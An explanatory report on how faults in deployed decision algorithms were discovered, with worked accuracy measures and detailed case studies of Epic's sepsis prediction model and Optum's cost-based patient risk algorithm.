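# How faults in deployed high-stakes algorithms were discovered

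## What counts as a fault and as its discovery

Hospitals, courts, welfare agencies and exam boards use algorithms to make or guide decisions about people, such as who gets extra nursing care, who waits for trial in jail, who has to pay back a benefit and what grade a pupil receives. Some of these algorithms are statistical models fitted to past data. Others are fixed rules that a clerk could work through with a calculator. Several turned out to be wrong only after months or years of use, and this report examines who discovered the faults and how.

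In the best-known cases, people outside the organisation running the algorithm discovered most of the faults. They mostly did so by comparing the algorithm's outputs with what happened to people, or by contesting decisions, rather than by explaining how a model worked inside. If that pattern is real, it matters to anyone deciding where to direct oversight, because funding explanations leaves less money for outcome data, access to code or appeals.

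### Four kinds of fault

A fault is a property of a deployed algorithm that makes its decisions inaccurate, unfair by some stated standard, or unlawful.

The simplest fault is poor accuracy. The sepsis warning model of the hospital software company Epic, for example, missed many patients who went on to develop sepsis. A model can also be good at predicting the wrong thing. Developers often cannot measure what their users care about, so they train the model on a measurable stand-in, called the proxy target. An algorithm sold by the health company Optum used patients' future costs as a proxy for how ill they were. A third fault is unequal errors between groups, which the news organisation ProPublica alleged in COMPAS, a score that US courts use for the risk that a defendant will be arrested again. Finally, a system that makes no predictions can still apply a rule that is unlawful or arithmetically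 wrong. Australia's Robodebt scheme spread people's yearly income evenly over the fortnights and used the result to demand that they repay benefits.

One algorithm can have several of these faults at once, but they are worth separating because each takes different evidence to detect. Establishing poor accuracy requires data on outcomes, and establishing unequal errors requires knowing who belongs to which group. Showing that a rule is unlawful may require only the rule and the statute. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) instead groups 283 reported failures from 2012 to 2021 by origin: impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after deployment, and vendors' false or inflated claims. That grouping is more useful for preventing failures and assigning blame than for working out how someone would notice them.

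Some objections to algorithms fall outside the definition. Johnson, Moharana and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Fall of an Algorithm* that a more accurate surveillance tool could still speed up the separation of families. Such a tool has no fault under this definition unless it breaks a law or a stated standard, even if it is objectionable for other reasons.

### Measuring how often a model is wrong

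Suppose a hospital runs a warning model on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom really have the illness. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Ill | Not ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 810 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of ill patients whom the model flags (60 of 100, or 60%). The false positive rate is the share of healthy patients whom it wrongly flags (90 of 900, or 10%). The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who are ill (60 of 150, or 40%). Overall, the model is right about 870 of 1,000 patients, while a model that never flagged anyone would be right about 900.

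PPV depends heavily on how common the condition is. If a model with the same sensitivity and false positive rate screens 1,000 benefit claimants, 10 of whom are cheating, it flags 6 cheats and 99 honest people, a PPV below 6%. A model can therefore have identical sensitivity and false positive rates in two groups but very different PPVs, so whether it looks fair can depend on which measure one uses.

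AUC measures ranking. It is the chance that a model gives a random ill patient a higher score than a random healthy one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the hospital table, the model flags only the ill patient in 54% of such pairs (0.6 × 0.9) and only the healthy patient in 4%. In the remaining 42% it flags both or neither. Counting these ties as half gives an AUC of 0.54 + 0.21 = 0.75. Real models usually produce graded scores, so ties are rarer and the AUC covers every cut-off.

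Calibration is how well the stated risks match what happens. If the model gives each flagged patient a 40% risk, it is well calibrated for them, because 40% of them are ill. If it gave them 80%, it would be badly calibrated, but the AUC would still be 0.75 because the ranking would be the same. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a real model for ovarian tumours, which had an AUC of 0.91 in 894 women. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change the AUC, but doctors would then advise even a woman at extreme risk against advanced surgery.

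None of these numbers is a fault by itself. Van Calster and colleagues note that doctors often use a cut-off of 10% for the ovarian model, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each woman who needs one. The same ratio of false to true fraud accusations would be a scandal. Every measure here also depends on the columns of the table, which somebody can fill in only by knowing who was really ill. That record is called the ground truth, and it can be very hard to get.

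### External validation and outcome audits

External validation here means that people other than the developer measure a model's accuracy on data the developer did not use. Medical statisticians are usually less strict about who does the measuring. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, require only a different but relevant dataset, so by their definition a developer can externally validate its own product. Requiring outsiders matters in practice. A systematic review, *Artificial intelligence in the risk prediction models of cardiovascular disease*, counted 380 newly developed models and 106 external validations, and none of the validations was independent. The same investigators built and tested the model in the same article, and they externally validated no model with an AUC below 0.7.

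A pass is also provisional, because performance varies between hospitals and over time. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) therefore consider it misleading to call a model "validated" merely because someone has run a validation study. Even such studies remain fairly rare in biomedical AI, according to *From bedside to bench*.

An outcome audit compares an algorithm's outputs with what later happened to the people it scored. It overlaps with external validation, and the main difference is the choice of outcome. A validation study normally keeps the developer's target, so a model that predicts costs could pass with an excellent AUC for costs. An outcome auditor can choose another outcome, such as how ill the same patients became, and exposing a bad proxy target requires that kind of comparison. A disaggregated audit reports error rates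 separately for each group of people.

### Signal, proof, acknowledgement

Discovery rarely happens in a single day. Someone notices that something is wrong (the first signal), evidence establishes the fault (proof), and the owner admits it (acknowledgement). Johnson and colleagues found a similar order in 40 campaigns against algorithms, 24 of which led to the algorithm's abandonment. Critics discovered an algorithm or its harm, gathered evidence and publicised it, and the owner usually responded only after that.

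The gaps between the dates can be short or long. When a researcher named Madland posted a picture on Twitter of himself with a Black colleague, the site's cropping algorithm showed only Madland. Other users posted their own test pictures, and Twitter, which had tested the algorithm for bias before using it, promptly promised to work on the problem. Madland's post was a signal, but it is less clear whether the users' tests amounted to proof, since they chose their own pictures and some posted counter-evidence. By contrast, when a user published harmful advice from Tessa, the US National Eating Disorders Association's chatbot, a vice-president of the association accused her of lying, then deleted the comment and retracted it.

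The first signs of a fault often come from people with no technical training. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes a product team that spent many months reducing gender and racial bias in image captions, but learned only after release that its system labelled mosques and synagogues as churches.

Finding a fault is also different from making public what insiders already knew. Pittsburgh tried out a predictive policing algorithm for more than a year before a public report revealed that it existed. A records request by students then showed that the city had rolled it out without meaningful consultation, which city staff presumably already knew. Undiscovered and concealed faults can be confused, even in famous cases, but they need different remedies. Undiscovered faults call for more measurement, while concealed ones call for disclosure duties, records laws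 and protection for whistleblowers.

This report classifies each case by its discovery route, the kind of activity that first produced public evidence of the fault. An earlier complaint by a claimant does not change the classification, nor does later newspaper coverage of a court ruling. When a discovery involved several activities, the case is classified by the one that obtained the data. ProPublica's reporters obtained COMPAS scores through a records request and then ran an outcome audit on them, so that case counts as a records request. Under this rule, people who can produce documents and statistics get more of the credit, and those who noticed a fault first without producing such evidence are left out.

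### Looking inside, and explaining from outside

Inside access means access to the code, rules, model file or training data, rather than outputs alone. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) divide access more finely in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They distinguish black-box access (choosing inputs and observing outputs), grey-box access (some internal information), white-box access (the whole model, including its learned weights) and "outside-the-box" access, which covers source code, documentation and training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) counts source code as white-box access instead.

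Casper and colleagues think black-box testing is too weak for a rigorous audit, partly because nobody can try all the possible inputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* defends it as the minimum any auditor should have, because it yields evidence about how the actual system behaves. These views differ in emphasis and can both be right. An outcome audit doesn't require querying the system at all, provided someone has kept the old scores and can link them to later records.

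How much inside access helps depends on the kind of system. Someone who reads a hand-written welfare formula alongside the statute can see where the two disagree. The source code of a complex trained model mostly describes how it was trained, while its behaviour depends on thousands or millions of learned numbers, and no one can work out that behaviour just by reading them.

Explanation methods are meant to get around this by showing which inputs or internal features drove a model's output. The common ones work after the fact, and *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) contrasts them with models that are interpretable by design.

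*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many altered copies of one case, runs them through the model, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. In the paper's example of a flu prediction, sneezing and headache are evidence for flu, and the absence of fatigue is evidence against it.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory to divide a prediction among its inputs. Suppose a model's average predicted risk is 10%. Knowing only that a patient has a fever raises it to 20%, knowing only that she has low blood pressure raises it to 14%, and knowing both raises it to 40%. If fever is added first, it gets 10 points and blood pressure gets 20. If blood pressure is added first, it gets 4 points and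 fever gets 26. SHAP averages over the two orders, so fever gets 18 points of the 30-point rise and blood pressure gets 12.

Saliency maps are a comparable method for images. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed how much a small change in each pixel would alter the score for a class such as "dog", and displayed the pixels with the largest effect. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the result for an applicant. In an example from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), a lender refuses a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have granted it at £45,000.

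Reading a simple model is different from all of this, because a short list of rules, or a sum of a few weighted inputs, is its own complete description. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that an explanation of a complex model must be wrong somewhere, because a perfectly faithful one would be the model itself and could replace it. Explanations can also leave out important information. She shows two nearly identical saliency maps for one picture, one offered as evidence that it contains a Siberian husky and the other as evidence that it contains a flute.

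In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) proved a formal version of a related suspicion. They start with every model an auditor thinks possible that gives the observed prediction, then keep only those that would also give the observed explanation. The explanation is uninformative if the remaining set is no less complex than the original, by a standard measure from learning theory. By this definition, SHAP explanations are uninformative when the model could be any decision tree, and counterfactuals are uninformative when it could be any smooth function. SHAP does become informative if the auditor already knows that the tree is shallow, but that nearly amounts to knowing that the model is simple enough to read directly.

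## External validation: the Epic sepsis model

More than half of US hospitals use Epic's records software. In 2017 Epic began offering a model inside that software to warn staff which patients were likely to develop sepsis, an extreme reaction to an infection in which the body damages its own organs. About a third of patients who die in US hospitals have sepsis. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague. This first version of the model was simple enough for a person to read directly. By 2021 about 170 customers, with hundreds of hospitals between them, were using it. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* points out that the Food and Drug Administration did not have to review the model before hospitals could use it.

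The model was a penalised logistic regression, which gives each input a weight, adds up the weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability. The penalty discourages large weights during fitting, so inputs that help little end up with weights at or near zero. According to Aquino (2019), reporting a talk by T. Scott Isbell of Saint Louis University Hospital, Epic's developers examined 350 items from the records of more than 400,000 hospital visits at three sites. At Isbell's hospital the software rescored every patient every 15 minutes. A score of 6% or more in the emergency department, or 8% or more on a ward, opened a pop-up on the clinician's screen. The clinician could go on to the standard sepsis orders, or reply that the symptoms did not fit or that treatment had already begun.

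Epic told its customers that the model had an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. An early public hint of trouble came from a mostly favourable study. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) compared the model with an older warning score over 8,206 stays at five Colorado hospitals. One author worked for Epic. The model beat the older score, with an AUC of 0.73 against 0.62. But it reached the alert threshold a median of seven hours after staff had drawn blood for a first lactate test, which is often a sign that a doctor already suspects sepsis.

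### The Michigan study

Karandeep Singh, a physician and researcher at the University of Michigan, chaired a committee that oversaw machine learning in the university's hospitals. He became curious about vendors who disclosed little about their tools, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, which draws on a report in *Wired*. His hospital had licensed the sepsis model, and no independent group had published a test of it.

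Michigan Medicine already held both the scores and the medical records, so Singh's team did not need Epic's cooperation. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) covers 27,697 adults who had 38,455 stays there between December 2018 and October 2019.

The researchers first had to decide who had really had sepsis, which no single test can establish. They counted a hospital stay as involving sepsis if it met either the surveillance criteria used by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or a second definition. The second definition required a diagnosis code for sepsis, plus two signs of body-wide inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours of one another. By this standard, sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%.

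The researchers then excluded scores that came too late to be predictions. The software keeps scoring patients after sepsis has set in and doctors have started treating it, when the record already contains plenty of evidence of sepsis. Counting those scores would credit the model for warnings nobody needed. On the remaining scores, the AUC was 0.63.

The hospital had set its alert threshold at 6, within the range Epic suggested. Mind Matters' *An Epic Failure* (2021) gives the full counts at that threshold:

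| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model alerted on 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Stays without sepsis outnumbered stays with it by 14 to 1, so even a false positive rate of 17% meant that most alerts were for patients who never developed sepsis. The model caught 843 cases in the 6,971 stays it flagged, less than twice the roughly 460 it would have caught by picking the same number of stays at random.

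The model's positive predictive value was 12%, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Even that figure assumes they assessed each patient once and counted sepsis at any later point in the stay. If they had reassessed patients every time the score passed 6 and counted only sepsis in the next four hours, they would have had to assess 109 patients per case.

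An alert is also of little use if the doctor is already treating the patient. In 660 of the 843 sepsis cases with an alert, the patient received timely antibiotics anyway (before onset or within three hours of it). An alert might have sped up treatment in the other 183. Some coverage, including Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, misread this result as the model catching only 7% of the patients whom clinicians had missed, when 183 is 7% of all 2,552 cases. Of the cases without an alert, 60% also got timely antibiotics, which leaves about 680 that got neither an alert nor timely antibiotics. The model therefore flagged 183 of roughly 860 late-treated cases, or about a fifth, though there were 38 hospital stays with alerts for each one it flagged.

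### Where the gap came from

Singh blamed the way Epic had built the model. He explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had counted cases as sepsis if hospitals billed them as sepsis, though billing habits differ between hospitals and even between services. Epic had also dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab work. Epic had therefore used sepsis that doctors recognised, dated to when they recognised it, as a proxy for sepsis itself.

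*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists the model's use of antibiotics as a predictor among the likely reasons for its poor performance. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the order enters the record and raises the score when the software recalculates it a few minutes later. If the hospital later bills for sepsis, the higher score looks like a correct prediction in a test on old records, even though the doctor had already suspected sepsis.

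*Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) describes a later Michigan study that used stored scores for 77,000 adults to measure how much the model's accuracy depended on timing. The AUC was 0.87 with scores from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 with only the scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 with only those from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The model and the hospital were the same throughout, so neither a change of hospital nor a change in the definition of sepsis can account for the drop. The drop from 0.87 to 0.62 is also bigger than the whole gap that Singh was trying to explain. It doesn't prove that antibiotic orders were responsible, because sepsis is also easier to detect later, when patients are more visibly ill. The researchers say only that they suspect the model was picking up on doctors' suspicions.

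Moving the model to new hospitals probably also worsened its performance. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, in a test on more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. Michigan Medicine is a large academic centre that takes complicated cases, so one would expect the model to do worse there. The model's age may be another factor, since Epic's training data dated from 2013 to 2015. *AI Gone Astray* (2022) reports that the AUC of a replica built on Epic's inputs fell from 0.729 to 0.525 over a decade. But the replica was a neural network, so this is weak evidence about Epic's own model, which is a regression.

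### Epic's reply

Epic rejected the findings. In a statement quoted in TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics*, the company objected that the researchers had skipped the tuning that should come before real use and had picked a threshold that flags many patients. It also claimed the 183 cases as a success because doctors might otherwise have missed those patients. Epic told Pew that the Michigan team had also defined sepsis differently and had failed to acknowledge two published studies of the model.

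Epic's complaint about the threshold is weak. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but the model would then have missed more than the 67% of cases it already missed, and the AUC of 0.63 does not depend on the threshold. Epic's point about tuning is stronger if tuning means refitting the weights to local patients, because rescaling the scores would not change how patients are ranked. Some hospitals reported benefits after refining the model, but the work took them at least a year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*. Customers would not have expected to need that work from Epic's documents, which gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

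Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over what counts as sepsis and when it begins. But he thought a definition based on billing codes alone was imprecise and of little use to hospitals or patients. The model's measured accuracy does depend on the definition of sepsis, but the 2024 results suggest that the timing of the scores mattered at least as much.

There is some evidence that the alerts helped patients. In a randomised trial at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, emergency patients got antibiotics sooner when staff could see the model's warnings, and they spent more days alive and out of hospital. Epic has cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that linked its system to a 4% reduction in sepsis deaths. These findings do not appear to conflict with the Michigan results.

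Wong, Otles and colleagues measured the model's accuracy, not harm to patients. Alerts from a model that predicts poorly can still prompt a busy team to act when they already half suspect sepsis.

### What customers could see

The model's details were largely hidden from the public, and Mind Matters described them as secret, but Epic said its customers' administrators could look up the full formula and all the inputs on their own systems. In Epic's *For Clinicians, by Clinicians* (2021), two of the company's clinicians add that users could hover over the display to see which parameters the model took into account.

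Isbell's talk supports at least part of this. In 2019, two years before the Michigan paper, he went through the inputs for a professional audience: demographics, vital signs, existing illnesses, lines and drains, blood counts and other laboratory values, and various drugs. He was surprised that lactate was missing. Aquino's report includes no similar remark about the drugs.

A customer could in principle have found the antibiotic problem by reading the model's formula. Suppose the weight on an antibiotic order had been 1.1 (an invented number). In a logistic regression, such an order would multiply the predicted odds of sepsis by e^1.1, or about 3, whatever else was in the patient's record. An administrator who noticed this might well have asked what use the score was before anyone had ordered antibiotics. If anyone did ask, the question doesn't seem to have become public before 2021. The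 administrator would still have needed outcome data to measure how much accuracy the model lost without those orders.

Customers could also have run the accuracy test, since Epic supplied a "validation utility" for checking the model on a hospital's own patients. In July 2021, a month after the Michigan paper, the health news site STAT reported that employees of several major health systems thought the model routinely failed to spot sepsis in advance and raised too many false alarms. STAT also found that Epic had paid some hospitals up to $1 million to use its algorithms. Michigan may have differed from other customers less in its access than in having researchers with the time and inclination to publish.

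### The second version

Epic released a new model in August 2022. It told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, 2022) that development had begun in February 2021, four months before the Michigan paper came out, and described the change as an ordinary upgrade. Yet the redesign addressed the main criticisms, which is as close as Epic came to acknowledging them. According to company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, Epic recommended training the model on each hospital's own data, adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset, and reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders.

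The new definition was Sepsis-3, an international standard based on organ dysfunction. Epic said Sepsis-3 had not existed when the company developed the first model. That may be true, but the standard appeared in February 2016, before the first model went on sale.

Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, all of which had first tuned it to their own patients. To compare the sites, they set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases:

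| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Median warning before onset (hours) | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| Sepsis cases excluded | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

These AUCs roughly match or exceed Epic's own figures for the new version (0.83 to 0.86). They were still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, a kind of test the first version had failed. However, most alerts are still false, and a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very poor results.

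The new model is unreliable in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers followed Epic's advice and excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so catching 60% of the remaining cases means catching only about 42% of the total.

The first version was still running silently in the background, so the researchers could score the same patients with both versions. Across the four sites, the first version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its PPV from 7% to 14%. It did worse than the new one at every site. But its AUC at the best site slightly exceeded the range Epic had originally advertised, so the 0.63 from Michigan Medicine in 2021 does not describe the model's performance in general.

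The new version is a gradient-boosted tree model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, and nobody can read it the way they could have read the old one. An editorial published alongside the 2021 paper raised the concern that more complex models might put up "insurmountable barriers" to local validation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. The four health systems could still validate this model because they needed only the scores and the patients' records, just as Singh's team had.

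In a newer study, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) examined the new version over 31,951 hospital stays and found less favorable results. The model had an AUC of 0.86 when judged in the usual way, by the highest score before onset. When they counted every score separately, the AUC fell to 0.62 and the PPV fell from 14.5% to 4%. Wong, Currey and colleagues also found lower figures when they counted scores separately, though their AUCs for sepsis at any later point in the stay were 0.72 to 0.83. Counting scores separately is arguably closer to a nurse's experience, because a nurse sees the current score and cannot know whether it will be the highest of the stay.

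Hospitals continued to adopt and use the old model after its fault was published. Two public hospitals in Houston switched on the first version in December 2022, eighteen months after the Michigan paper and four months after Epic released the replacement. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) evaluated it on 145,885 emergency visits there in 2023. The model raised an alert in 41% of the 5,433 sepsis cases, and half of those alerts came after sepsis had begun. According to Epic, by August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

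## Comparing scores with patients' health: the Optum algorithm

Optum's algorithm was designed to predict patients' future medical costs, and it did this well for both Black and white patients. But hospitals used it to find the patients who most needed help, and Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score.

Many US health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes for people with complicated chronic illnesses. According to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, patients in these programmes get specially trained nurses and extra primary-care visits so that staff can act before a problem becomes serious. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals cannot enrol everyone. The Washington Post (2019) traces the demand for software that selects patients to the Affordable Care Act, which gave health systems a financial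 incentive to keep people well.

Ideally, a hospital would enrol the patients who would benefit most. Benefit is hard to predict, so hospitals assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. Optum's product, Impact Pro, was also built on the assumption that these patients would cost the most. It used a year of a patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs but not race, to predict the patient's total medical costs in the following year.

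In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a large academic hospital that used these scores. The hospital automatically identified patients for enrolment if they scored above the 97th percentile. If a patient scored above the 55th percentile, the hospital sent information about her to her primary care doctor and asked whether the patient would benefit from enrolment.

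### Equal scores, unequal illness

The researchers found the bias during routine statistical checks while studying the effects of care management programmes, according to Nature's *Millions of black people affected by racial bias in health-care algorithms* (2019). One of them, Christine Vogeli, also directed evaluation at the Massachusetts health system Partners HealthCare. She told The Washington Post that her team there had mapped the highest scores when it first tested the algorithm and found them concentrated in some of Boston's most affluent suburbs. The team then used the scores only in a limited way, alongside other information. This early sign of a problem concerned wealth rather than race, and it seems to have stayed inside the organisation for some time.

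The hospital's data covered 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white, from 2013 to 2015. For each patient, the researchers had the algorithm's inputs and score. They also had the diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs and insurance claims from the year the score was supposed to predict. They had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished the analysis, and no confidentiality agreement limited what they could publish.

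Their test was a form of calibration, with health in place of the algorithm's own target. If H is a patient's health and R her score, an unbiased algorithm should satisfy

E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, white],

which means that Black and white patients with the same score are equally ill on average. The main measure of health was the number of active chronic conditions. At the 97th percentile, where automatic identification began, Black patients had 4.8 conditions and white patients 3.8, a gap of 26%.

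A count of conditions includes only those that doctors have diagnosed, so Obermeyer and colleagues also compared test results. At equal scores, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function, more anaemia and higher cholesterol. Earlier research suggests that the difference in blood sugar alone would correspond to a 30% difference in mortality. The programme could have distorted the comparison by improving the health of people with high scores, but the researchers checked for this and ruled out a large effect.

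The researchers then estimated how much the gap affected who was selected. In a simulation, they compared white patients just above the cut-off with Black patients just below it, and swapped any pair in which the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients on either side of the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients above the 97th percentile from 17.7% to 46.5%.

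Both figures are shares of the people selected, and only about 3% of all patients scored above the cut-off. The paper's abstract refers to "the percentage of Black patients receiving additional help", and Tech Brew (2019) used similar words, which could be misread to mean that 17.7% of Black patients were getting help. The 46.5% figure measures the gap better than it predicts what a repaired algorithm would do, because the swaps relied on knowing who turned out to be ill and did nothing for sick white patients below the cut-off.

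The algorithm selected too few Black patients relative to how ill they were. They had an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions, against 1.2 for white patients. An auditor who looked only at scores and at who was selected might have concluded that the algorithm favoured Black patients, because they made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the cut-off, and their average score was slightly higher than that of white patients.

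### Accurate about costs

The scores looked fair when the researchers compared them with costs. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. At the median score, the figures were $5,147 and $4,995. These differences of 3% to 4% are much smaller than the 26% gap in chronic conditions.

Both results can be true because hospitals and doctors spent less on Black patients who were equally ill. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less when the specific illnesses were also the same. Black patients had less surgery and fewer specialist visits, but more emergency care and dialysis.

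An ordinary accuracy check can miss this fault, as an invented example shows. Ann, who is white, and Beth, who is Black, each have four chronic conditions. Ann sees specialists regularly, and her care costs $3,000 per condition, or $12,000 in total. Beth finds it hard to get time off work and misses appointments, so her care costs $2,400 per condition, or $9,600 in total. If a model predicts both women's costs perfectly and the hospital enrols anyone with predicted costs of at least $12,000, the hospital will enrol Ann but not Beth.

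| | Ann | Beth | Beth with a fifth condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic conditions | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Predicted cost | $12,000 | $9,600 | $12,000 |
| Actual cost | $12,000 | $9,600 | $12,000 |
| Enrolled? | Yes | No | Yes |

The model already predicts both women's bills perfectly, so an auditor who compared the predictions with the bills would find no error, and trying to make the model more accurate would not help Beth. An explanation method could correctly attribute her lower score to her lower past spending. An auditor would find the fault only by comparing the scores with the number of health conditions each woman has, because Beth needs five conditions to get the score that Ann gets with four.

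The gap in actual spending probably has several causes. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients may struggle with transport, work or child care, and that some doctors may treat Black patients differently. They also cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor. Those with a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care.

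Researchers had known for at least two decades that the health system spent less on Black patients than on others with the same needs. In 2016 the Society of Actuaries published an evaluation of the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind, including Optum's, and judged their accuracy by how well they predicted costs. Someone who knew both facts could have guessed that the scores would understate Black patients' needs, but would still have needed the health records to measure by how much.

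### Changing the target

The researchers had more access than most outside auditors get. Scores, race and health records were enough to detect the fault, but to find its cause they also had to know what the algorithm predicted. In testimony to the US Senate titled *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) argued that regulators can evaluate algorithms from their predictions alone, without "opening the black box". The 2019 paper emphasizes inside access more, because outsiders without it can only guess why a disparity arises.

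The researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data to test whether the target was the cause. The models differed only in their target: total costs, avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays) or the number of active chronic conditions. None used race. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile in data held back from training.

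| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the selected group, with the same kind of model and the same inputs. The patients selected this way accounted for about a quarter less of the hospital's total costs, but almost the same share of avoidable costs, which these programmes are mainly meant to reduce. A hospital that cared only about saving money would therefore have had little reason to target total costs. Predicting avoidable costs would have served it better, and would also have selected more Black patients than predicting total costs did.

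After finishing their analysis, the researchers took it to the manufacturer, which repeated it on its own national data for 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. At equal risk scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. This result shows that the problem was not limited to one hospital, although the figure cannot be compared directly with the 26% gap found there because it is a sum over a whole population.

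The researchers and the company then kept the inputs and the training process but replaced future cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell 84%, from 48,772 conditions to 7,758. An article from Chicago Booth, the business school where co-author Sendhil Mullainathan worked, gives the reduction as 86%, but the paper's counts support 84%.

### Optum's reply and the New York regulators

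Obermeyer and colleagues did not name the company or its product. The Washington Post identified Optum in its coverage of the paper, and Nature added the name to its story on 26 October 2019.

On 25 October two New York officials, the financial regulator Linda Lacewell and the health commissioner Howard Zucker, wrote to the chief executive of UnitedHealth Group, Optum's parent company. They called the results unacceptable and "unlawful in New York", whether or not anyone had intended them, according to Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. They cited the published study as evidence and told the company to show that Impact Pro was not discriminatory or stop using it. The legal basis was a New York ban on insurers relying on a discriminatory algorithm, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm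 after racial bias claims*.

Optum had confirmed the researchers' measurements and was working with them on a fix, but in public it called both their conclusions and the hospital's use of the model "misleading". Morse reports in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* that the company made this criticism after thanking the researchers for validating that the model was "highly predictive of cost". Optum argued that cost was only one of many pieces of information hospitals should use to select patients, and that the most important was the doctor's own knowledge of the patient. UnitedHealth added that the model's purpose was to predict cost, according to Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm*.

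The researchers agreed that the model predicted cost well. They objected to hospitals using those predictions to decide who needed care. The defence that the model predicted cost as intended is therefore accurate, but it doesn't address their objection.

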